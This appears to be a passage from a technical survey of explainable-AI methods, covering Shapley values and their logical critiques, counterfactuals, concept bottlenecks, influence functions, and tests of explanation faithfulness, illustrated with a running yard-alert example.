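These methods date from 2013 to 2017, and researchers still rely on them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) lists SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients among the influential explanation methods. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) reports that scientists routinely apply SHAP, LIME and gradient maps in fields from neuroscience to economics. Both papers give researchers' descriptions rather than counts of users, and offer little evidence about what banks or hospitals use.

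Oh and Jin also warn against the common mistake of treating an attribution as evidence of how the world works. Even a perfectly faithful attribution describes only the model. For example, the yard's alert score may depend on the hour even if the likelihood of a break-in does not.

Much of the later work tries to make attributions faster to compute and less noisy. FastSHAP, which Popoola and Sheppard describe, trains a second network to predict the SHAP values, so an explanation can be computed quickly, without thousands of queries. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of an image, which removes much of the speckle. Expected gradients replaces the single reference in integrated gradients with an average over the training data. HiResCAM drops the averaging step in Grad-CAM because that step can make the heat map misrepresent the prediction.

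Exact calculation seems to make explanations more stable. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) added slight noise to the inputs of models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar and scored the stability of the explanations, with 1 meaning no change. On a random forest, TreeSHAP, which calculates exactly, scored 0.90 and LIME, which samples, scored 0.70. On a neural network, where SHAP also has to sample, SHAP scored 0.69 and LIME 0.74. The data set had 253 records and the audit covered 30 cases, so the results are only suggestive.

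None of these changes removes the need to choose a comparison. Some methods report joint effects as separate items, so they don't have to split the one in the yard example. The Shapley–Taylor interaction index, one of several such methods in Sarpong and Commey's survey, would give 0.2 to night, 0 to the truck and 0.6 to the two together. An analyst can read that list easily, but the number of pairs grows fast as features are added. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and the pixels of a 224 by 224 image form more than a billion.

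## What do counterfactuals, sufficient reasons, concepts and examples add?

The guard in the yard acts on an alert rather than on a score of 0.9. The system raises the alert whenever the score is above a threshold, say 0.5. She may want to know what would have prevented the alert, or which facts were enough to trigger it, and she can't learn either from shares such as "night 0.5, truck 0.3". With an image classifier, the shares are also assigned to pixels, when she would rather hear about wheels, or about earlier nights that looked like this one.

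### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. To find such a change, a program keeps the trained weights fixed and adjusts the input. For an input x and a desired score y′, it looks for the altered input x′ that solves

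min over x′, max over λ, of λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is a penalty for missing the desired score, and d is the distance from the actual case. In practice the program solves for x′, raises λ, and repeats until the score is close enough. The search can get stuck in different local minima, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random inputs, and the different end points can serve as several explanations. Only the person running the search needs access to the model, so an applicant can use the result without it.

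The distance they recommend is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how far feature k typically lies from its median in the data. A change therefore counts for less if the feature varies a lot anyway. This distance also tends to leave most features alone, which keeps the explanation short.

The choice of distance strongly affects the result. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the search tended to alter the grade average, because its range is narrow, and proposed averages of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. With the distance above, it changed the exam score instead. The search also proposed values such as 0.1 for race,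 which the data record only as 0 or 1, so the researchers ran it once with each permitted value and kept the closer result.

The final counterfactuals for two black students raised their exam scores and changed their race to white, while those for three white students changed only the exam score. The same network scored all five, so a white student who concluded that race played no part in the model would be wrong. Wachter and colleagues warn that although a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the decision depended on race, one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the decision was independent of it.

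Tonight's alert in the yard would not have occurred if the truck had been absent, or if it had been day instead of night. Both counterfactuals are true and each changes one feature, but a guard who reads only the first will blame the truck, while her manager, who reads only the second, will blame the hour. The distance formula could rank the two changes, but it has trouble with yes-or-no features. If trucks are present less than half the time, the median for that feature is 0 and so is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which the formula divides by. Somebody then has to choose a weight for trucks by hand, and that choice determines which reason comes first.

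Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what they can change, such as whether a truck leaves, rather than when morning comes. A counterfactual may still be poor advice. For a model of diabetes risk, one counterfactual was that a woman would score 0.51 if her insulin level after two hours were 154.3 and everything else about her stayed the same. In a real body, one such measure rarely changes alone. Wachter and colleagues defend treating the variables as independent by arguing that people can use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their records, where a typing error does change one field and leave the rest. They accept that doctors choosing a treatment might need a causal model.

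Useful counterfactuals are even harder to find for images, because the nearest input with a different label is often the same picture with noise too faint to see (an adversarial example). The counterfactual "It would not have been a truck if these 900 pixels had been slightly darker" is correct, but it doesn't help the guard.

### Sufficient reasons

One can also look for the facts that were enough to produce the decision. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, treat this as a problem in formal logic. An *abductive explanation* of a decision on input x is a set S of features such that

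for every possible input z: if zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then decision(z) = decision(x)

and no feature can leave S without breaking this guarantee. What the analyst sees is a rule, such as "if it is night and a truck is present, the system raises an alert".

| Alert when score is above | Sufficient reason tonight | Single changes that cancel the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Night and truck together | Day; no truck |
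| 0.25 | Night alone | Day |

At a threshold of 0.25, an empty yard at night still sets off the alert, because it scores 0.3. The explanation no longer includes the truck, although the truck's Shapley value, measured against an empty yard by day, is still 0.3. A guard who reads "night alone is enough" learns that the alert will sound throughout every night and that someone should raise the threshold. The two right-hand columns of the table are connected, because a sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every change that cancels the alert. Otherwise, that change could cancel the alert while the supposedly sufficient facts stayed the same.

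The computation starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time. It drops a feature if a solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints) finds no input that changes the decision while the other remaining features stay fixed. At 0.25, it first lets the hour vary and finds that a truck by day scores 0.1, so night has to stay. It then lets the truck feature vary, finds no quiet input, and drops that feature. To do this with a neural network, Ignatiev and colleagues write every unit as linear constraints plus a yes-or-no variable for whether its sum is positive. If the solver finishes, the result is proven for every input in the permitted range, whereas LIME fits its weighted sum to a sample.

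The proof takes a lot of computation. The procedure needs only one solver call per feature, but a network with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of positive and negative sums, and in the worst case no solver can avoid an enormous search. The result may not be the shortest explanation, and finding the shortest can take a number of calls that grows exponentially with the number of features. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026), which tries to improve the method for neural networks, points out that there may also be several explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 2 if both of two whole numbers are zero or less, and 1 otherwise. For the input (3, 2), either number alone is a sufficient reason for the output, and the analyst gets whichever one the program tries to drop last.

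"Every possible input" can also include inputs that never occur. In a yard where trucks come every night and never by day, "night" would be enough in practice to guarantee an alert at the 0.5 threshold. The formal definition still requires both "truck" and "night", because an empty yard at night is a possible input.

### The logicians' case against Shapley values

An exact definition of which features a decision needs allowed researchers to check whether Shapley values pick out the same ones. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared the SHAP tool's output with exact Shapley values on small logical classifiers and found that the two almost never ranked the features in the same order. They call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation and *irrelevant* if it belongs to none. They found that some relevant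 features had an exact Shapley value of zero, while some irrelevant ones had high values.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, work through a very small case:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The case to explain is the top row. Whenever feature 1 is 1, the output is 1, regardless of feature 2. SHAP starts from the average output over all four rows, 0.75, and averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. If feature 1 comes first, it raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, a gain of 0.25. If feature 2 comes first, it raises the expected output to 1.25, and feature 1 then lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. Feature 1 therefore gets a value of 0. Feature 2 adds 0.5 in one order and nothing in the other, so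 it gets 0.25.

Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones even when a model has no strange outputs like 1.5. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this can happen in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. In one of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples, a model outputs x₂ when x₁ is 1, and x₃ when x₁ is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), the model never uses x₃, yet x₃ gets a Shapley value of 1/8.

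Shapley values can mislead people who use them to decide where to look. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that, for a single classifier, the feature that matters most can get a value of zero while a feature that serves no purpose in any explanation gets the largest value. This is its answer to the objection that Shapley values and abductive explanations measure different things. The objection has some basis, since feature 1 in the table above does raise the expected output as often and as far as it lowers it.

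Nobody disputes the arithmetic, and the reply successfully defends Shapley values as a measure of expected output. But it doesn't justify the common reading of a zero value as "this feature had no influence". An analyst with a SHAP chart who wants to know whether changing one feature would change the decision should test that change directly, which takes one query.

The critics have since narrowed their claim. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called any tool whose theory rests on Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws only to v, the function that assigns a worth to each set of features, and keeps Shapley's averaging rule. The replacement v is 1 if a set of features is sufficient for the decision and 0 if it isn't. In the four-row example, feature 1 now gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. In the yard example, night and truck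 get 0.5 each at the higher threshold, and night gets 1 at the lower one. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that such functions are as hard to compute as the old one, so the replacement doesn't make exact scores easier to compute.

### Concepts: testing a finished network

Rules about single features are useful for a claim form with 20 fields, but not for an image with 50,176 pixels. Concept methods instead use properties people have a word for, such as "striped" or "wheeled".

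Kim and colleagues published the best-known of these methods, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), in 2018. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, describe how it works. The analyst collects pictures that show the concept and a random set for comparison. A program runs both sets through the network, records the outputs of the units at one layer, and fits a flat boundary between the two groups. The direction v at right angles to this boundary stands for the concept. For each picture of the class in question, the program then computes

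sensitivity = ∇h · v

where h is the class score as a function of that layer's outputs. The sensitivity is positive if a small step in the concept's direction would raise the score. The TCAV score is the percentage of the class's pictures for which it is positive.

This partly solves the puzzle of the two units in the first section, where unit A computed wheels + road and unit B computed wheels − road + 1. TCAV would find the direction for "wheels", (1, 1), which raises A and B together and is at right angles to the boundary between pictures with and without wheels. The direction for "road" is (1, −1). If the network's truck score is 0.9A + 0.3B, a step towards wheels raises it by 1.2 and a step towards road raises it by 0.6. The analyst can therefore see that the network uses roads as evidence of trucks. However, both concepts get a TCAV score of 100%, because the percentage doesn't measure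 how large the sensitivities are.

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili object that a flat boundary may not separate the concept from everything else, particularly in early layers, and that the gradient describes only very small steps, a weakness shared by saliency maps. They add that the score measures only a correlation. If "lab coat" scores highly for the class "doctor", the analyst still doesn't know whether everyone the network labels a doctor wears a lab coat, or whether everyone in a lab coat gets the label. Their own method trains a copy of the network's upper layers to detect the concept, then checks whether the concept is necessary or sufficient for the class.

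A more basic limit is that TCAV tests only the concepts that someone thinks to test. A radiologist would think to test for fluid in the lungs long before she would think to test for a metal token.

### Concept bottleneck models

The concept may also be missing from the network, or too scattered to find. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore train a model to predict a list of concepts from the image, and then to predict the answer from those concepts alone. They tested it on 36,369 knee X-rays, grading arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. They also tested it on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour.

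They trained the two halves in three ways. In independent training, the second half learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the first half's predictions. Joint training adjusts both halves at once to reduce the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

| Model | Knee grade: root mean square error | Bird species: share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
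| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The trade-off between accuracy and explainability that Gunning and Aha assumed appears in the bird task but not in the knee task. In the knee task, the sequential model matched the standard network with only about a quarter of the data. The bottleneck models also identified concepts more accurately. Koh and colleagues used a linear probe, much as TCAV does, to look for the bird concepts in the standard network. The probe was wrong on 9% of them, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models.

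A user can also correct the model's concepts. If the radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can set that concept to zero, and the model recalculates the grade. In a simulation, correcting just two concepts reduced the error on the knees from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, so the result doesn't show how much a busy radiologist would reduce the error.

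Bottlenecks also gave some protection against shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, while the bottleneck models misclassified between 48% and 50%. A concept such as a red wing occurs in many species, so it appears against many backgrounds in training, and the background is a poor clue to it. The bottlenecks' error rate is still high, and Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and test.

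### Leakage

A bottleneck explains a decision only if each concept's score carries information about that concept and nothing else. Training can also encode other information in the score's exact value, which is called *leakage*. For example, a pneumonia model with the concept "fluid in the lungs" might give 0.95 to X-rays with fluid from Mount Sinai and 0.80 to those with fluid from the NIH. Both scores mean "fluid present", so the concept would pass an accuracy test. But the second half of the model could still tell the hospitals apart and use that difference as a shortcut again, while the explanation mentions only fluid.

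Joint training encourages this because it rewards the first half for anything that helps the second. Koh and colleagues note that the joint model did better on birds than the other bottleneck models because it may modify the concepts to improve the final answer. They also trained a joint model on the knee task with a very low λ, so concept accuracy counted for little in training. Replacing that model's concept scores with the true ones slightly increased its error, as one would expect if the second half had learned to use other information in those scores. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which studies the same two tasks, acknowledges that its results depend heavily on λ, which a list of concepts does not show.

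Concept labels can also distort what a network learns. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels, so a crow is labelled as having black wings even in a photograph that hides them. A network trained on such pictures has to infer the wings from the rest of the bird, so its "black wings" score partly indicates that the bird is a crow.

One precaution is to round the concept scores to yes or no before the final step. If accuracy then falls sharply, the final step was partly using information in the decimals, though some of that information may have been real uncertainty about whether the concept was present.

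### Concepts without human labels

People had to label those ten or 112 concepts. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) avoided this by using two existing models. They asked GPT-3, a language model, for the features that help people recognise each class, the things usually seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. GPT-3's lists worked better than those from ConceptNet, a large store of everyday facts. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, replaced the human labeller. The researchers trained one unit per concept to respond to the same images as CLIP did, and discarded the concepts for which this failed. The final layer is a weighted sum with only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, few enough for a person to read them all.

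The model was moderately less accurate than the standard network. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, it used 4,505 concepts and got 71.95% right, against 76.13% for the standard network. On the birds it got 74.31%, against 76.70%. However, the only evidence that a unit means what its name suggests is its agreement with CLIP, which also makes mistakes. A list of things usually seen around a cow will also probably include grass, which makes the shortcut one of the model's named concepts, though the analyst can see it and delete it.

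*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) applies a related design to text to predict whether a clinical trial will finish or stop early. A sparse autoencoder extracted candidate features from a small language model, and a second language model named 11,082 of them. Shen kept a name only if a model given the name alone could pick out the passages where the feature was active. Only 1,772 names passed. The predictor uses 162 of these concepts and records each as present or absent, so extra information cannot leak through fractional values.

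On 250 trials it reached a balanced accuracy of 65.2, where 50 is chance, while the language model deepseek-v4-flash reached 61.0 unaided. When that model also received the detected concepts and the past outcomes of trials with each concept, it reached 71.2. The size of this gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 16.9 points. The concepts are also only associated with outcomes. Trials that require tissue confirmation of cancer stopped early more often, but deleting the requirement would not by itself keep a trial from stopping early.

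### Examples: prototypes and influential cases

Doctors and lawyers often explain a judgement by pointing to an earlier case, and a *prototype* network explains its classifications in a similar way. It stores a few patches of training pictures for each class, measures how close the parts of a new picture come to each stored patch, and adds up the similarities to get the class score. The analyst sees the stored patch beside the matching part of the new picture. Because the score comes from these comparisons, the explanation is part of the decision rather than a later reconstruction.

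The word "close" is a weak point because it refers to distance between the network's internal numbers, which doesn't show what two pictures have in common. In the two-unit network, a truck on a road has the values (2, 1), a truck in a warehouse (1, 2), and an empty road (1, 0). The truck on the road is equally far from the other two, although it shares wheels with the first and a road with the second. An analyst who sees two pictures of trucks will assume that the network matched the trucks, but it may have matched the lighting.

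*Influence functions* trace a decision back to the training data. They estimate how the model would have changed if one training example had been missing, without training it again. With n examples, the estimated change in the weights from removing example z is

(1/n) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

where ∇L(z) is the slope of the error on z, and H is the table of second derivatives of the average training error, which describes how sharply that error curves. Multiplying the result by the slope of the error on the new case gives the estimated effect of z on that case. The analyst gets a ranked list of training examples, which is a good place to look for wrong labels.

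For example, a model might predict how long a truck will stay by averaging three past stays of 1, 2 and 6 hours, which gives 3 hours. If the error is half the squared difference, H is 1 and the slope for the 6-hour stay is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula estimates that dropping that stay would lower the prediction by 1 hour, to 2. The true result is 1.5 hours, the average of the other two stays. With 1,000 past stays, the estimated change would be off by only about 0.1%.

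Influence estimates are much less reliable for deep networks than for an average. The derivation assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped error, but a deep network's error has many low points and training usually stops short of any of them. H has one entry for each pair of weights, which makes nearly 50 trillion for the pneumonia network, so programs have to approximate it too. Basu, Pope and Feizi tested the estimates in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). They found them fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones, and the quality varied considerably between test cases. An analyst with a list of the five most influential X-rays therefore can't assume that the network would have decided differently without them. Retraining without them would be a better check, but one run is not enough, because two networks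 trained on the same data from different random starting weights can also disagree about a case.

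## How can one test whether an explanation is true of the model?

Researchers have no list of a network's real reasons to compare an explanation with, so they test its faithfulness indirectly. Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility. Researchers instead damage a network and check whether the explanation changes, train a network with a known fault and check whether the explanation reveals it, or remove the features that an explanation cites and check whether the network's score changes. These tests can show that an explanation is false, but passing them does not prove that it is true.

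### Scrambling the network

A heat map that is true of a network must depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps meet this requirement. They replaced the weights of a trained image network, Inception v3, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working down until nothing learned was left. At each stage they recomputed the heat map for the same picture and compared it with the original map.

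They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it correctly predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise, and on new images it did no better than guessing. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values at each layer on the way back, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map. An analyst would not have noticed anything wrong, because these maps are crisp and follow the object. They closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

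Integrated gradients had a mixed result. On the map for a picture of a bird, the bird was still recognisable after several stages of scrambling. But the signs of the values became random almost as soon as the top layers were scrambled, and a map of absolute values doesn't show this. The bird stayed recognisable because the formula multiplies the slopes by the picture's distance from the reference, and random slopes multiplied by a picture still look like the picture. For the same reason, the shape of a handwritten digit on a black background stays visible after any amount of scrambling.

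Adebayo and colleagues offer the tests as a way to reject a method for a particular task, not to certify one. A program that turned a network's weights into meaningless speckle would pass, since different weights would give different speckle.

Whether a method fails can also depend on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing more than one object, so that a network trained to recognise a shape and one trained to read a digit had to use different parts of the same image. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. A photograph of a single bird contains little besides the bird for a map to outline. The 2018 result is good evidence against trusting Guided Backpropagation on ordinary photographs, but it doesn't show that the method never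 responds to what a network has learned.

### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can be fairly sure of a network's reasons if they trained it to rely on a cue they chose. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In one experiment they pasted a hospital tag onto the X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. In others they added stripes or blurred the background. To check that a network had learned the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and required more than 85% of those images to switch to the cue's class. They also trained networks without the cue, for which the figure had to be below 10%.

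They then compared each heat map with an ideal map that marks only the tag. On their scale, identical images score 1 and two unrelated photographs score below 0.005.

| Method | Hands: network relies on tag | Hands: network ignores tag | Dogs: network relies on tag | Dogs: network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
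| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods marked the tag nearly as strongly when the network ignored it as when the network relied on it. A radiologist who sees the metal token highlighted therefore can't conclude that the network used it. Guided Backpropagation, which failed the scrambling test, was the best of the four at marking a tag that mattered but the worst for false alarms. For the dogs, the plain gradient came closer to the ideal map on the clean network than on the faulty one.

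These figures all come from images that contain the hospital tag. An analyst who suspects nothing may be looking at images without it. For three of the methods, the faulty network's maps of hand images without the tag differed from the clean network's, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. But an analyst has no clean network for comparison, and a difference between the maps would not identify the tag as the cause. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

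TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept the analyst names, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and gave fewer false alarms. It had difficulty detecting the blur. If nobody tested for the tag, the scores for the medical concepts showed no measurable sign of a problem. Influence functions also helped only if the researchers started from an image with the cue and knew what to look for among the training images.

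Adebayo and colleagues then gave the explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible false cues and told the other group nothing. The median ratings for the classifier with the shortcut were:

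| What participants saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the classifier. Among people without a warning, the explanations lowered the median rating only from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. People who saw influential training images also gave a sound classifier a 3.

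*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some post-hoc explanations may be effective even when the shortcut is unknown, and proposes a way to measure this for any type of explanation. Even if an explanation scores well, people might still be unable to use it to spot the fault.

Attribution can help confirm a suspicion about a visible cue. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing it for images that contain the cue and for the class the cue is supposed to favour. Attribution can give false alarms, so it is safer to edit the image as well, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on the COVID-19 X-rays.

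### Deleting the cited features

Planting a shortcut means training a new network. Deletion tests work on a finished model and a single decision. Jay DeYoung and colleagues defined two of them for *ERASER* (2019), a collection of language tasks in which human annotators had marked the passages that support each answer. An explanation that picks out the same passages as the annotators is plausible. To find out whether it is faithful, one changes the input and watches the score. If R is the set of words or features that the explanation cites,

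comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because the score should fall when the model loses the features it relied on. Despite its name, sufficiency should be low, because it measures how far the score falls when the model is given only the cited features, which should support the score on their own.

In the yard example, the score tonight is 0.9. Removing "night" means changing it to day, and removing the truck means emptying the yard.

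| Features cited | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Score with them alone | Sufficiency gap (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Truck | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Night and truck | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |

Citing night alone gives a comprehensiveness of 0.8, the highest that any explanation can reach here. It also leaves a gap of 0.6, because an empty yard at night scores only 0.3. The explanation passes one test and fails the other, and both results are right, because the high score depends on its being night but night is not enough to produce it. Citing both features does at least as well on each test. However, an explanation that cites every feature always has a gap of zero, so comparisons are fair only between explanations of the same length.

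The results depend on both the model and the explanation method. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, applied both tests to SHAP explanations of a language model that predicts which human-rights articles a court case involves. They trained the model with and without an extra penalty to reduce stereotyping, using five random starting points. The penalty didn't change the quality of the predictions or make them fairer, but the sufficiency of the explanations got worse in all five runs. A penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect. A good result for SHAP on one model therefore doesn't carry over to another, even if the two predict equally well.

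The main objection to deletion tests is that they create inputs absent from the model's training data, such as a sentence with its key words missing or an X-ray with a grey square. If the score falls, the cause may be the input's strangeness rather than the loss of a relevant feature. In a yard where trucks come every night and never by day, removing either feature alone gives a scene that has never occurred, either a truck by day or an empty yard at night. All four scores in the first two rows of the table come from such scenes, so the model's training gives no assurance about any of them.

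Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the supposedly important features from the data and trains the model again. Because the new model has been trained on the altered inputs, a large drop in its accuracy shows that the features carried information. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that people who need explanations often have no access to the underlying model. Retraining also produces a different model from the one being explained. If one removed the metal token from the chest X-rays and retrained, the new network could recognise the hospital from many other regions and predict just as well, even if the old one had relied on the token.

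A deletion test can also fail to separate good explanations from bad ones. In a malnutrition study, Ralinirina and colleagues replaced features with their averages. One model's deletion score stayed at about 0.620 whether they replaced the top three features or 82 of the 83, and whether SHAP or LIME had chosen them. They attribute this to the model's overconfidence. The study was small, but a score that stays this flat is a warning that the test isn't measuring the explanation.

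### Which test should count?

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency judge a list of features. *Explanation infidelity*, a criterion from Yeh and colleagues, judges the numbers in an attribution. It treats them as predictions of how far the score will fall:

infidelity = average of (sum of the removed features' numbers − actual fall in the score)²

The tester chooses which removals to average over, and a low average is good. For tonight's alert, the gradient values were 0.8 for night and 0.6 for the truck, and the Shapley values were 0.5 and 0.3.

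| Removed | Actual fall | Gradient's prediction | Shapley values' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Truck | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Which explanation scores better depends on how the tester removes features. When the tester removes one feature at a time, the gradient has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.09. When the tester removes both together, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0 and the gradient has an infidelity of 0.36.

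Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals also occur between criteria by constructing a model with four yes-or-no features and three explanations of the same output. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different explanation first. The model is ordinary in that its score never falls when a feature is added.

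They compare eight criteria and conclude that measurement error is not the main cause of the disagreement. A faithful explanation is accurate about the model, but an explanation such as "night" can mean either that the score depends on night or that night alone is enough for the score. Its accuracy can't be checked until someone decides which meaning applies, and they think the intended use should determine that.

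Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to people they refuse, listing the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are then 2 each for credit history and credit use, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the lender's record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

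Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear on the notice. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both cases, but they argue that the comparison should be with an applicant near the approval threshold, because the notice is meant to explain why this application fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows that choice, although its worked example uses a much stronger applicant.

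### When methods disagree

People who use explanations at work often run into these conflicts. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies; 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all the interviewees ignored differences in the size of the numbers, which they didn't consider comparable between methods. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign.

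The simplest measure that the researchers built from these answers is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

In the yard example, Shapley values measured against an empty yard by day rank night first, while those measured against an empty yard at night rank the truck first. The agreement between the two rankings is 0 for k = 1. For k = 2 it is 1, because there are only two features. A reported agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without k and the total number of features.

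In a separate online study, the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more about them. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about the model. The paper treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model.

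Some disagreement will remain if features carry the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete, and reports that the proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. Suppose trucks are in a yard every night and never during the day. One training run may produce a model that relies on the hour, and another an equally accurate model that relies on the truck. A faithful ranking has to change between the two models, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same is false of one of them, and one that ranks the features equally is incomplete. This matters to an analyst whose vendor retrains the system every month, because the main reason for a decision may change even though nothing in the yard has changed.

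### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what anyone can infer from SHAP or integrated gradients about a single fixed model. The limit concerns small changes to the input, such as whether the score would rise if a feature increased a little.

Suppose an alert score depends on the number of hours since dusk. At dusk it is 0.1, and now, four hours later, it is 0.7. In system A the score rises steadily all night. In system B it reached 0.9 an hour ago and has been falling since. With dusk as the reference, SHAP and integrated gradients both attribute 0.6 to the hour in both systems, because completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the current score and the score at dusk. A guard therefore cannot use the 0.6 to predict whether the score will be higher in ten minutes,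 which it will be in system A but not in system B.

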